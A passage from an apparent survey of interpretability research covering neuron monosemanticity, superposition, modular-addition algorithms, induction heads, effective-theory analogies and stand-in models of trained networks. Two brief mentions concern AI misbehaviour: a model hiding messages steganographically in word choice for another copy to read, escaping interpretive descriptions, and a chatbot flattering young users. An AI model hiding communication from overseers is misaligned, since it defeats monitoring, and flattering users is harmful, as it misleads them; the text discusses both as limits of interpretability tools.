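In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on the minimum activation strength included and on what counts as a single job.

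Stronger evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers found the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the polysemanticity, it should have persisted in a network of the same size.

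Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. A network that classifies photographs can save space by ignoring the differences between cars. The toy model of superposition is unlikely to produce this outcome, because its loss measures the error on each feature separately and its features have nothing in common.

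In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons do rather than what makes them fire. When a neuron in a transformer fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it makes the token "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

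Cammarata's colleagues reached a similar conclusion about another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). This *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

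### What the neuron findings weaken

These findings make polysemantic neurons much weaker evidence of superposition. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may have a single effect, cover a broad concept, or result from a poor architecture. The findings also weaken the claim that researchers must learn a dictionary before they can study a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

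The findings are consistent with the toy result that superposition can happen, and they make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in all, and they all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another. So if nearly every neuron adds one clear concept, some of the concepts' directions must overlap, unless the neurons share only a few thousand concepts.

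Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes the same distinction. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. According to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, even someone who knew every feature could misread the weights. Because features have to pass through the narrow residual stream, two that never occur together can still have a large weight between them, and the reader would see a connection that does nothing useful.

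Clean neurons also don't guarantee a short explanation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000. The largest needed a smaller share, 21.5%, but that was still about 286,000 neurons. Someone could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together.

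*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges another assumption of the toy model, that features are directions and more of a direction simply means more of the feature. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly one applies it. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Neither should happen if the assumption holds. Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, so these experiments also show only that language models can treat directions this way, not how often ordinary features behave like that. That possibility is already a problem for a guarantee that has to hold under deliberate attacks.

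### Two ways to add on a clock

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap around at 113 as hours on a clock do at 12, so 100 + 50 is 37. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model memorized those first and only much later began to get the others right. The researchers then worked out from its weights and activations how it computed the answers to sums it hadn't seen.

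The network turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines two numbers by means of the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2.

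This was an unusually complete explanation of a trained network, but later in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a transformer's architecture are enough to make it learn modular addition with a different algorithm. The original algorithm, which they named the *Clock*, has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes this possible because its weights vary with the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to always give both inputs the same weight, the network still learned the task.

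It used an algorithm they called the *Pizza*, which begins by averaging the two points on the circle. The average has the horizontal coordinate

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the vertical coordinate is the same with sin(w(a + b)/2) at the end. So the average lies along the angle halfway between a and b, or in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling the angle gives w(a + b) either way. The weakness is the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. The network then has to rely on its other frequencies.

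Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart, because the strength of the answer depends on a − b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. When they varied the attention gradually between the two designs, networks tended to switch abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some ran both at once. All of these networks could give the right answers, so even in the toy setting the task and the data did not determine the mechanism.

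### How language models add

A language model learns ordinary addition from text, in decimal notation and along with everything else. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights add numbers whose sum is below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight component that grows with the number. When they replaced a model's activations with the corresponding points on a fitted helix, the model kept much of its ability to add, so the helix captures much of the information the model uses for addition. They proposed that the models combine the helices with a version of the Clock, although they could not trace every step.

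In the same year, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer. Another uses something like a memorized addition table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama 3 and described its arithmetic as a large collection of rules of thumb, each of which makes certain answers more likely when the inputs fit a pattern.

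The circles found in the toy network also appear in language models. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so a researcher who knew the toy result would have had good reason to look for a circle of period 10. There was no reason to expect the toy's particular frequencies to carry over, and they did not. Because 113 is prime, every frequency serves the toy network equally well, while decimal notation makes periods of 2, 5 and 10 special. How language models get from two numbers to their sum is still disputed. The competing accounts may be compatible, since a set of memorized rules for last digits could be what a Clock looks like when examined one neuron at a time. Even so, the toy result does not justify inferring that a new language model uses the Clock.

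### Copying with induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic studied transformers that had attention but no ordinary layers of neurons. This simplification let them write the network's output as a sum over paths from the input tokens and read much of its behavior from the weights. Networks with one attention layer could only learn which tokens tend to follow which others. In networks with two, the researchers found a copying mechanism built from a pair of attention heads.

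Suppose a story introduces a Mrs. Quillby, whose name the model splits into "Qu", "ill" and "by", and that "Qu" comes up again a page later. The mechanism works in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer has already written, at every position, which token came just before. The position of "ill" therefore carries the information "preceded by Qu".
2. At the new "Qu", a head in the second layer searches for positions with that information and attends to "ill".
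3. The same head copies what it finds there, which makes "ill" the likely next token.

The head in the second layer is the *induction head*. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on having seen the name in training. Researchers can use such sequences to look for induction heads in any transformer.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly, early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at *in-context learning*, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads took away most of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened together. Olsson and colleagues suggested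 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

Many people also use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a good model answers "late". Literal copying can't produce that answer, because "late" is not in the prompt. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output encodes the task, in 12 language models. Removing the function-vector heads hurt performance on such prompts far more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models.

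They also found that many function-vector heads had started out in training as induction heads. This may partly explain why induction heads had looked so important, since a head's early behavior does not show what it will do in the finished model. The 2022 and 2025 results are compatible, because repeating names and phrases helps a model predict the 500th token of ordinary text, while identifying the task helps it with prompts that contain examples. The copying mechanism is real and widespread in language models, but its share of in-context learning depends on what is measured, and for learning from examples it is smaller than many people had assumed.

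### Mice, peas and small networks

Researchers who present results on toy networks often hear the objection that they have not shown anything about large language models. Defenders of small models compare them to laboratory mice. In the 1990s, the cancer researcher Judah Folkman found two drugs that cured mice by cutting off the blood supply to their tumors. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, Folkman answered that doctors could probably help a mouse with cancer. He claimed only what his evidence supported, and the work was still worth doing. Gregor Mendel likewise studied peas because their traits were easy to isolate and count, even though heredity in general is not as simple as it is in peas.

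In a small network trained on a known formula, researchers can trace the whole computation and repeat the training many times to see whether the same mechanism appears. They needed a network this simple to work out the Clock algorithm. After studying a small network, they can check which findings also hold in larger models.

Since Folkman's discovery, treatments that block the growth of blood vessels have reached millions of patients, but his own two drugs did poorly in American trials. The widely used drugs, such as bevacizumab, are different molecules that work on the same principle. Findings from toy networks seem to have a similar record so far. Circular representations of numbers reappeared in language models, but with different frequencies and perhaps a different way of combining them.

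Critics are right that some mechanisms appear only at scale. Even among toy models, induction heads need two layers, so studying one-layer attention-only models would never reveal them. Function-vector heads also matter more in larger models than in small ones. These cases rule out inferring that a large model lacks a mechanism because small models lack it, but they are a much weaker objection to looking in large models for mechanisms found in small ones.

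### What a check adds

Until researchers have checked a toy-model result in a large language model, it supports the claim that a mechanism is possible and gives a prediction about the conditions under which the behavior should appear. It gives little reason to think the mechanism is likely in the large model. Researchers choose toy tasks partly because small networks solve them in ways people can understand, so the published cases are not representative even of small networks.

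Different checks support different claims. Finding the component in a language model, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads, shows that it exists there. Changing it and watching the output, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the helix, shows that it contributes to the behavior they tested. To claim that it is the main cause, researchers also have to compare it with rival mechanisms, as Yin and Steinhardt did. The ranking of those mechanisms can change with model size. A failed check rules out the proposed explanation of the language model's behavior, but not the claim that a network can work that way.

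Superposition in the residual stream is harder to check than addition or copying. Elhage and colleagues could count the features stored in their toy model because they had defined the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, and the usual way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder, whose design already assumes that features are sparse directions and may outnumber the dimensions. A large dictionary of readable features is therefore weak evidence for superposition unless researchers can also use those features to predict what happens when they change the network.

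## Setting a cutoff and bounding the error

Someone who describes a network by its active sparse-autoencoder features and ignores the rest needs to know how much the ignored part could change the behavior of interest. Physicists address this kind of question with an *effective theory*, a description meant to hold only down to a stated level of detail, called its *cutoff*, with an estimate of the error from leaving out anything finer. Engineers rely on such theories when they design bridges, as Manohar points out in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018). They have to measure the stiffness of steel, but they don't need to know the mass of the Higgs boson.

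### What Fermi's theory leaves out

In 1933, Enrico Fermi described the decay of a neutron as an event at a single point, where the neutron turns into a proton, an electron and a neutrino. In the theory physicists use today, these particles interact by exchanging a W boson, whose mass is about 80 GeV. (One GeV is roughly the mass of a proton, since physicists measure mass and energy in the same units.) *Top quark physics in the Large Hadron Collider era* (2017) shows how to get from the modern theory to Fermi's. If the W boson carries an energy E, the strength of the interaction is proportional to

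1/(80² − E²) = (1/80²) × (1 + (E/80)² + (E/80)⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the 1 in the last bracket, so its result is too small by a fraction (E/80)² of the true value. Including the next term reduces this fraction to (E/80)⁴.

| Energy | Error of Fermi's theory | Error with one more term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GeV | 0.02% | 0.000002% |
| 10 GeV | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% |
| 70 GeV | 77% | 59% |

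At 80 GeV there is enough energy to produce a real W boson, and above that, adding terms makes the answer worse. At low energies the theory is very accurate. For the decay of a muon, which has a mass of about 0.1 GeV, its error is about two parts in a million.

Accuracy alone does not make a description an effective theory. Manohar contrasts Fermi's theory with a simple quark model that predicts the properties of protons and similar particles to within about 25%. The quark model is not the first term of a series, so there is no next term to calculate that would improve it or estimate its error. Most descriptions of trained networks have the same limitation. The expansion in depth over width, discussed earlier for infinitely wide networks, is one of the few exceptions.

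### Finding the limit without reaching it

Physicists used Fermi's theory for decades without knowing the mass of the W boson, but they could still tell that the theory had to fail at some energy. The strength of the interaction it describes depends on the Fermi constant G, about 0.0000117 per GeV². Probabilities have no units, so they have to depend on a combination such as GE², where E is the energy, which reaches 1 at about 290 GeV. At roughly this energy, the theory starts to predict probabilities above 1, a breakdown that *Bottoms Up* (2022) describes. This is only an upper limit on where the theory fails, since it is already badly wrong at 70 GeV.

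Physicists cannot use the Fermi constant alone to determine more precisely the energy at which Fermi's theory fails, because the constant depends only on the ratio of the W boson's coupling strength to its mass. A boson with half the mass and half the coupling would give the same constant, but the theory would then fail at 40 GeV. According to *Analysis of General Power Counting Rules in Effective Field Theory* (2016), physicists can find the true scale, M, from low-energy measurements by comparing successive terms of the series. For example, if the interaction at 10 GeV is 1.6% stronger than Fermi's theory predicts, then (10/M)² is about 0.016, and M is about 80 GeV.

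Researchers could try the same extrapolation with a description of a network. A single accuracy score doesn't show where the description will fail, but measuring how its error grows as inputs become less familiar might. Physicists can extrapolate the error of Fermi's theory because they know the form of the next term. Unless researchers have a comparable reason to expect the error of a network description to grow smoothly, they can't rule out a sudden jump.

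People also have to take the warning seriously. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) recounts a 1960s calculation, following Ioffe and Shabalin, of how the weak force would disturb quantities such as nuclear energy levels. The calculation put the cutoff so low that physicists should already have seen Fermi's theory fail in experiments. Most physicists largely ignored the result, probably because they distrusted such calculations.

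How much an omission matters also depends on the *observable*, the quantity the description is supposed to get right. In a hydrogen atom, the weak force shifts the energy levels so little that physicists can ignore it unless they need an accuracy of about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts. But the weak force is the main cause of a slight difference between left and right in atoms, because the electromagnetic and strong forces are symmetric between left and right. Manohar concludes that no universal rule determines which corrections are small.

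### Removing detail one step at a time

Physicists drop detail systematically through renormalization, the averaging procedure behind the earlier fluid example. Each step removes the finest-scale variables (*coarse-graining*) and then adjusts the remaining constants so that the description still predicts the large-scale observables.

Suppose each magnet in a long row points up or down and tends to match its neighbors. The correlation between neighbors, t, is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are independent. Magnets two places apart then have a correlation of t², so if we delete every second magnet, we can describe the remaining row exactly by replacing t with t². If t starts at 0.9, repeating this five times gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, so magnets 32 places apart in the original row are nearly independent.

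If we add a weak magnetic field that favors "up", the field is stronger in the new description, because the field on each surviving magnet also includes the original field's effect on its deleted neighbors. After the same five steps, it is about 18 times as strong as at the start. Physicists call quantities that grow under coarse-graining, such as the field in this row, *relevant*, and those that shrink, such as the correlation, *irrelevant*.

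A quantity that is irrelevant in the technical sense may still be the only cause of something we care about. Fermi's interaction is irrelevant because GE² shrinks as the energy falls, but neutrons would not decay without the weak force.

An effective theory works well when there is a *separation of scales*, meaning that fine details can vary within some range without noticeably changing the coarse behavior. Manohar traces this separation to *locality*, meaning that things interact directly only with what is nearby. In the row of magnets, deleting one affects only the two beside it. Greenspan and colleagues note that on a two-dimensional grid, the same deletions create direct links between magnets that are far apart. A physicist can remove those links, but then the simplified grid no longer reproduces the observables exactly.

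### Are effective theories true within their range?

Williams (2017) argues in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* that we should interpret an effective theory by asking what our world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true within its range. The cutoff makes "approximately" less vague because it marks where to stop trusting the theory. Many philosophers instead ask what the world would be like if a theory were true in every respect, which Williams argues is the wrong question about a theory that physicists know to fail at short distances.

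Even within that range, some parts of a theory may not correspond to anything. Williams identifies them using the philosopher William Wimsatt's test of *robustness*, under which a thing is robust if we can detect or derive it in several independent ways. For example, when physicists put a theory of one kind of fermion (a class of particles that includes electrons) on a four-dimensional grid, a simple version describes sixteen kinds. More careful versions confine the fifteen extra kinds to a term that shrinks with the grid spacing and whose form depends on the method used. The original fermion is the same in every version, so we have good reason to believe in it and to treat the others as products of the grid.

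Researchers can apply this test to sparse autoencoders by training several with different dictionary sizes and random starting weights. Greenspan and colleagues cite evidence that different training runs can divide the same activations into different features. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder more than the network.

*A Problem of Scale* (Ruetsche 2025) questions a popular argument about why simple theories work so well at low energies. Suppose an unknown theory applies at energies up to a very high Λ₀, and we want to describe physics at a much lower energy Λ. Renormalization appears to multiply the strength of an interaction by (Λ/Λ₀)^(d−4), where d is the interaction's "mass dimension", a number that reflects its units. If d = 6 and Λ is a hundredth of Λ₀, the interaction becomes 10,000 times weaker. Only a few simple interactions have d of 4 or less, so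 only those should matter at low energies.

Ruetsche points out that the factor comes largely from a convention. Physicists make each constant dimensionless by multiplying it by a power of the changing cutoff Λ. If they used the fixed Λ₀ instead, the suppression would disappear. The argument also seems too strong, because it leads us to expect theories without suppressed interactions, but Fermi's theory, a standard effective theory, is built on a suppressed interaction.

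These objections to the explanation are serious, but they don't affect the error estimates. The estimate of 25% at 40 GeV comes from comparing Fermi's theory with a better one, and it doesn't depend on how anyone removes the units.

Ruetsche's earlier paper, *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), bears more directly on Williams's position. It argues that renormalization only moves the grounds for skepticism up a level. According to *Challenges to Effective Realism*, the worry is that the set of theories physicists compare may leave out some possibilities. An element could then survive every change they consider and still fail under one nobody has thought of.

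Part of this worry goes away for neural networks, because researchers can check a description against the complete network, whereas physicists don't have the true theory to check against. But researchers still have to choose which inputs and internal changes to test, and they may miss the case in which the description fails.

### What a scheme for networks takes in and returns

Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools that come with error bounds like those of effective theories, an approach they call *scale-aware interpretability*. They use renormalization to specify what a good simplification should take in and what it should return, but they do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict physical sense. The table applies their specification to a hypothetical study of refusal.

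| | Part of the scheme | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Features | 16,000 dictionary items at one layer |
| Takes in | A scale and a cutoff | Keep "weapons", but don't distinguish kinds of weapon |
| Takes in | An observable and an error budget | The refusal rate on a stated set of prompts, to within 1 percentage point |
| Returns | A smaller set of features | 40 coarse features |
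| Returns | A relevance ordering | The 40 features, ranked by their effect on the refusal rate |
| Returns | A bound on what was dropped | Everything else can move the refusal rate by at most 1 point |

The last row is the hardest to achieve. If X is the observable, h the activations and d a change to the part that the description discards, the goal is to show that

|X(h + d) − X(h)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the error budget. Greenspan and colleagues would ideally like a strict bound for every component below the cutoff, but they think that a probabilistic one is more realistic. Current tools provide neither. A sparse autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, which says nothing about how far the omissions could move a particular observable.

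The bound could fail if a model uses details that the description discards. Greenspan and colleagues mention steganography, in which a model hides information in tokens that look random. Suppose a model encoded a message in its choice between "big" and "large". A description that kept only the meaning of the text would omit the message, even if another copy of the model read and acted on it.

### Learned cutoffs and imposed ones

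Training sets an *implicit* cutoff, because a network with limited size and data learns distinctions only down to some level of detail. The researcher's tool can also set an *explicit* cutoff, for example through the size of a dictionary or the number of principal components.

Kernel regression, the method that infinitely wide linearized networks carry out, gives a clear example of an implicit cutoff. If the training data consist of n examples with noise of variance σ², the method learns roughly a fraction

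λ/(λ + σ²/n)

of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it learns 99% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1, half of one with eigenvalue 0.001, and 1% of one with eigenvalue 0.00001. The cutoff therefore lies near 0.001, and ten times as much data would lower it to 0.0001. Howard and colleagues used renormalization in 2025 to remove the unlearnable patterns a few at a time, and compensated by adjusting the noise term. According to Greenspan and colleagues, this predicts how the error falls with more data on many real datasets.

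An explicit cutoff, such as the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, is easier to see. As researchers enlarge the dictionary, one feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a good explicit cutoff should respect the implicit one. A researcher may choose a coarser description than the network's own, but a dictionary that draws finer distinctions than the network has learned would produce features that the network doesn't use.

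This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows where a language model's implicit cutoff lies. Greenspan and colleagues suggest looking for sudden drops in a kernel's eigenvalues and for directions along which the activations hardly vary. But low variance is only a hint, as the earlier principal components example showed.

### Why low variance does not mean low relevance

Suppose that activations vary independently along two directions, a with variance 1 and b with variance 0.001, and that the next layer computes

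y = a + 100b.

Each direction contributes its variance times the square of its weight to the variance of the output. Direction a contributes 1 × 1² = 1, and b contributes 0.001 × 100² = 10. A principal-component summary that keeps a and discards b retains 99.9% of the variance in the activations but loses 91% of the variance in the output.

The relevance ordering therefore has to account for how later layers use each direction, and it has to be defined for a specific output. For a second output that ignores b, the order would be reversed. The ordering also depends on the inputs, because b could vary more on new ones. If its variance rose to 0.01, its contribution to y would rise to 100.

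Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob suggested a minimum standard in replies to readers of *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier forum post. Under this standard, researchers would report the size of the difference between a network's activations and their description of them, and also model that difference as Gaussian noise with the right correlations. In the example above, discarding b gives a reconstruction error of only 0.001, but passing noise of that size through the next layer would reveal the loss of 10. Vaintrob compares this to how physicists treat an impure metal, modeling the nearest impurities one by one and the distant ones as statistical background. Similarly, a researcher might describe a few circuits in detail and treat the rest of the network as noise.

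Small contributions can also add up. Suppose a description discards 1,000 independent directions, each with variance 0.001 and weight 1. Together they give the output a standard deviation of 1. But if each shifted by one of its own standard deviations so as to raise the output, the output would rise by about 32. A probabilistic bound can therefore be much tighter than a strict one. Even the strict bound needs a limit on the size of d, since a large enough shift along any direction that affects the output would exceed the allowed error.

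Rare features are especially easy to lose. A feature that is 0 on almost every input and 10 on one input in a million has a variance of only 0.0001. Most variance thresholds would discard it, even if it determined what a chatbot did on that input.

Physicists know a related trap, the *dangerously irrelevant* quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but which they cannot set to zero. For example, suppose that a material settles at the magnetization m that minimizes the energy

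−m² + um⁴.

The minimum is at m = 1/√(2u), which is about 7 when u is 0.01 and about 71 when u is 0.0001. If u is zero, there is no minimum. As u shrinks, the term with u matters less for small m, but the location of the minimum depends on it more.

Greenspan and colleagues list four possible reasons why discarding small components might spoil a prediction: the researcher chose the wrong scale, the wrong cutoff or the wrong measure of relevance, or a feature is dangerously irrelevant. The list is helpful for fixing a tool, but it also makes the general approach hard to refute, because a failed test can always be blamed on one choice of scale without ruling out the others.

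### No known scale, locality or fixed points

In physics, distance and energy give an obvious order in which to remove detail. Networks have no such order, and attention can link any two tokens directly, however far apart. Manohar's reason for expecting a separation of scales depends on a notion of which parts are near each other, so it does not apply to networks.

Greenspan and colleagues concede much of this. They say "nearby" could mean neighboring tokens, inputs that are similar under some kernel, or something else. They expect that a natural scale, if there is one, will combine several of the quantities researchers can now measure. They also say nobody knows how to rescale a network's constants after each step, since the constants have no physical units to guide the choice. They warn that if the chosen scale fits the network badly, the simplified description could become cryptic, with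 connections running everywhere.

Diffusion models are the best case for setting a cutoff because their training adds noise in steps, which provides a scale. Heavy noise leaves only the overall composition of an image, while light noise also preserves textures and edges. Language models track both slow-changing features, such as topic and tone, and fine details of grammar, but their training does not order these by scale in a comparable way.

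Greenspan and colleagues also answer that the choice of scale in physics doesn't have to be precise, because many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. This is encouraging, but physicists learned it from systems for which they already had at least one working scheme. Nobody has one for a large language model, so we can't yet check whether different schemes would lead to the same theory.

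Another objection is that networks may not have *fixed points*, descriptions that another round of coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Independent magnets are an example, since squaring a correlation of 0 gives 0. Fixed points are the end points behind the universality classes discussed earlier. Greenspan and colleagues admit that there is "no fundamental reason" to expect them in networks. They propose to stop coarse-graining at the level where the observable is measured, because going further would probably leave only noise, much as it does with the magnets.

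This reply works for a claim about one network, because bounding how much the discarded features can affect its refusal rate doesn't require a fixed point. But without a fixed point or some other reason for universality, researchers would have to establish the bound again for each new network.

Greenspan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a finished method. They want to start with networks trained on artificial data whose levels of detail are known, to check whether a scheme recovers those levels. They expect rigorous bounds to come first in such toy models, and they warn that the bounds may weaken in realistic networks or require too much computation for the largest ones.

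### What plays the part of the regulator?

A field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* thought the analogy lacked an essential part, the *regulator*. Calculations in quantum field theory often give infinite answers because they include contributions from arbitrarily high energies. Physicists first introduce a regulator, such as a rule that ignores energies above some limit, which makes the answers finite but dependent on that limit. Renormalization then redefines the theory's constants to absorb the dependence. The commenter asked what the regulator is for a neural network and what justifies it.

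Greenspan and Vaintrob replied that a rule for merging variables can replace the regulator in a discrete system. In Roberts and Yaida's theory, for example, passing the activations through one more layer serves as this rule. They also described the ratio of depth to width as one cutoff and suggested that the data supply another, but said more work is needed to understand how the two fit together.

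A network's calculations are finite from the start, so the request for a regulator is partly misplaced. Another commenter observed that calculations in interpretability become unreasonably complicated, but nobody has shown one that fails to converge. A cutoff still needs a justification, though. Physicists can ignore the W boson at 1 GeV because they know how little it changes the result. A researcher who sets the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has no comparable reason for choosing that size.

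The same commenter doubted that anyone can decide what matters by looking only inside the network. Measuring importance by the effect on the next token includes too much, since a model may wander off the subject and return without any harm. It can also miss what matters most to people. The commenter's example was a chatbot that harms young users by calling every nonsensical idea they have "very insightful". Someone could have a description that reproduces this chatbot's token probabilities to within a tiny ε and still not learn from it that the praise was a problem.

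## Testing a simplified stand-in for a trained network

Nobody can yet prove a limit on how far a simplified description of a large language model can differ from the model, but researchers can often measure the difference. They turn the description into a *stand-in model*, a simpler model that replaces all or part of the trained network. For example, if someone describes an attention head by four directions, the stand-in is the same network with everything outside those four directions deleted from that head. Researchers run the stand-in and the original on the same inputs and compare the results.

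Write f for the original, g for the stand-in, and

d(P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x), for an input x drawn from a collection P.

Researchers usually build a stand-in from one collection of inputs, P, and report d(P) or a similar measure. Predicting the network's behavior on another collection, Q, requires d(Q), which can be large even when d(P) is small. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the two models can make mistakes on different inputs. If each is right on 75% of the inputs, they may agree on as few as half of them.

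### A stand-in for matching brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how much d(P) and d(Q) can differ. The researchers trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}). The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

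The researchers scored the models on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. Accuracy was perfect on new strings with a familiar pattern of opening and closing, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses the depth to find the right bracket. For this, the second layer's head computes a *query* for the current position and a *key* for each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with key i gives a score sᵢ, and position i receives the share of attention

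e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training strings. The second replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones. The third, *one-hot attention*, left the keys and queries unchanged but gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

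With only four dimensions left, the stand-in still made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. It clearly diverged on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Someone who studied the four-dimensional version would therefore have expected the network to fail on strings it got right. The version with one-hot attention was accurate on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. Someone who studied that version would have expected the network to succeed in some cases where it failed.

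### Why the errors run in both directions

A simplification can delete information that a network needs or a weakness that it has. In the bracket models, one strong direction in the keys and queries encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Suppose the unmatched brackets so far are "(" at depth 1, "[" at depth 2 and "{" at depth 3. The next closing bracket has to match "{". Knowing that the depth is odd rules out "[" but not "(". A method that keeps only the strongest directions can easily lose the finer information needed to tell depth 1 from depth 3.

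The errors fit this account. When the original and an eight-dimensional stand-in made mistakes at depths below 11, both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, which never occurred in training, the original often succeeded where the stand-in failed.

One-hot attention can outperform the original because it puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Suppose the correct bracket scores 5 and every other position scores 0. With 10 other positions, the original gives the correct bracket 94% of its attention. With 200, it gives only 43%, even though the correct bracket still has the highest score. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. Friedman and colleagues found that the original spread more attention over other positions on deeper strings, even when the correct bracket ranked first. The one-hot version does not have this weakness,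 so studying that version could not reveal it.

Building the stand-in from more varied data might reduce the first kind of error. But the researchers would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs would look like, and they might still lose an important direction that varies little. One-hot attention uses no data, and it still failed on one kind of new input. Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with the retina, which they used to study with simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so no experiment with those patterns could have revealed what they do.

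Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger transformers trained to predict the next character of code in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was not noticeably lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

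The largest drop was in a head that appears to be an induction head, the copying mechanism described earlier. When the simplified model kept 16 of the head's 64 dimensions, it agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. The head evidently needs more dimensions to copy in unfamiliar code than a test on Java suggests.

This second test counted only characters that the original had predicted correctly, so any disagreement made the stand-in look worse. To detect a stand-in that performs better than the original, researchers also have to include characters that the original got wrong.

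### What sparse autoencoders leave out

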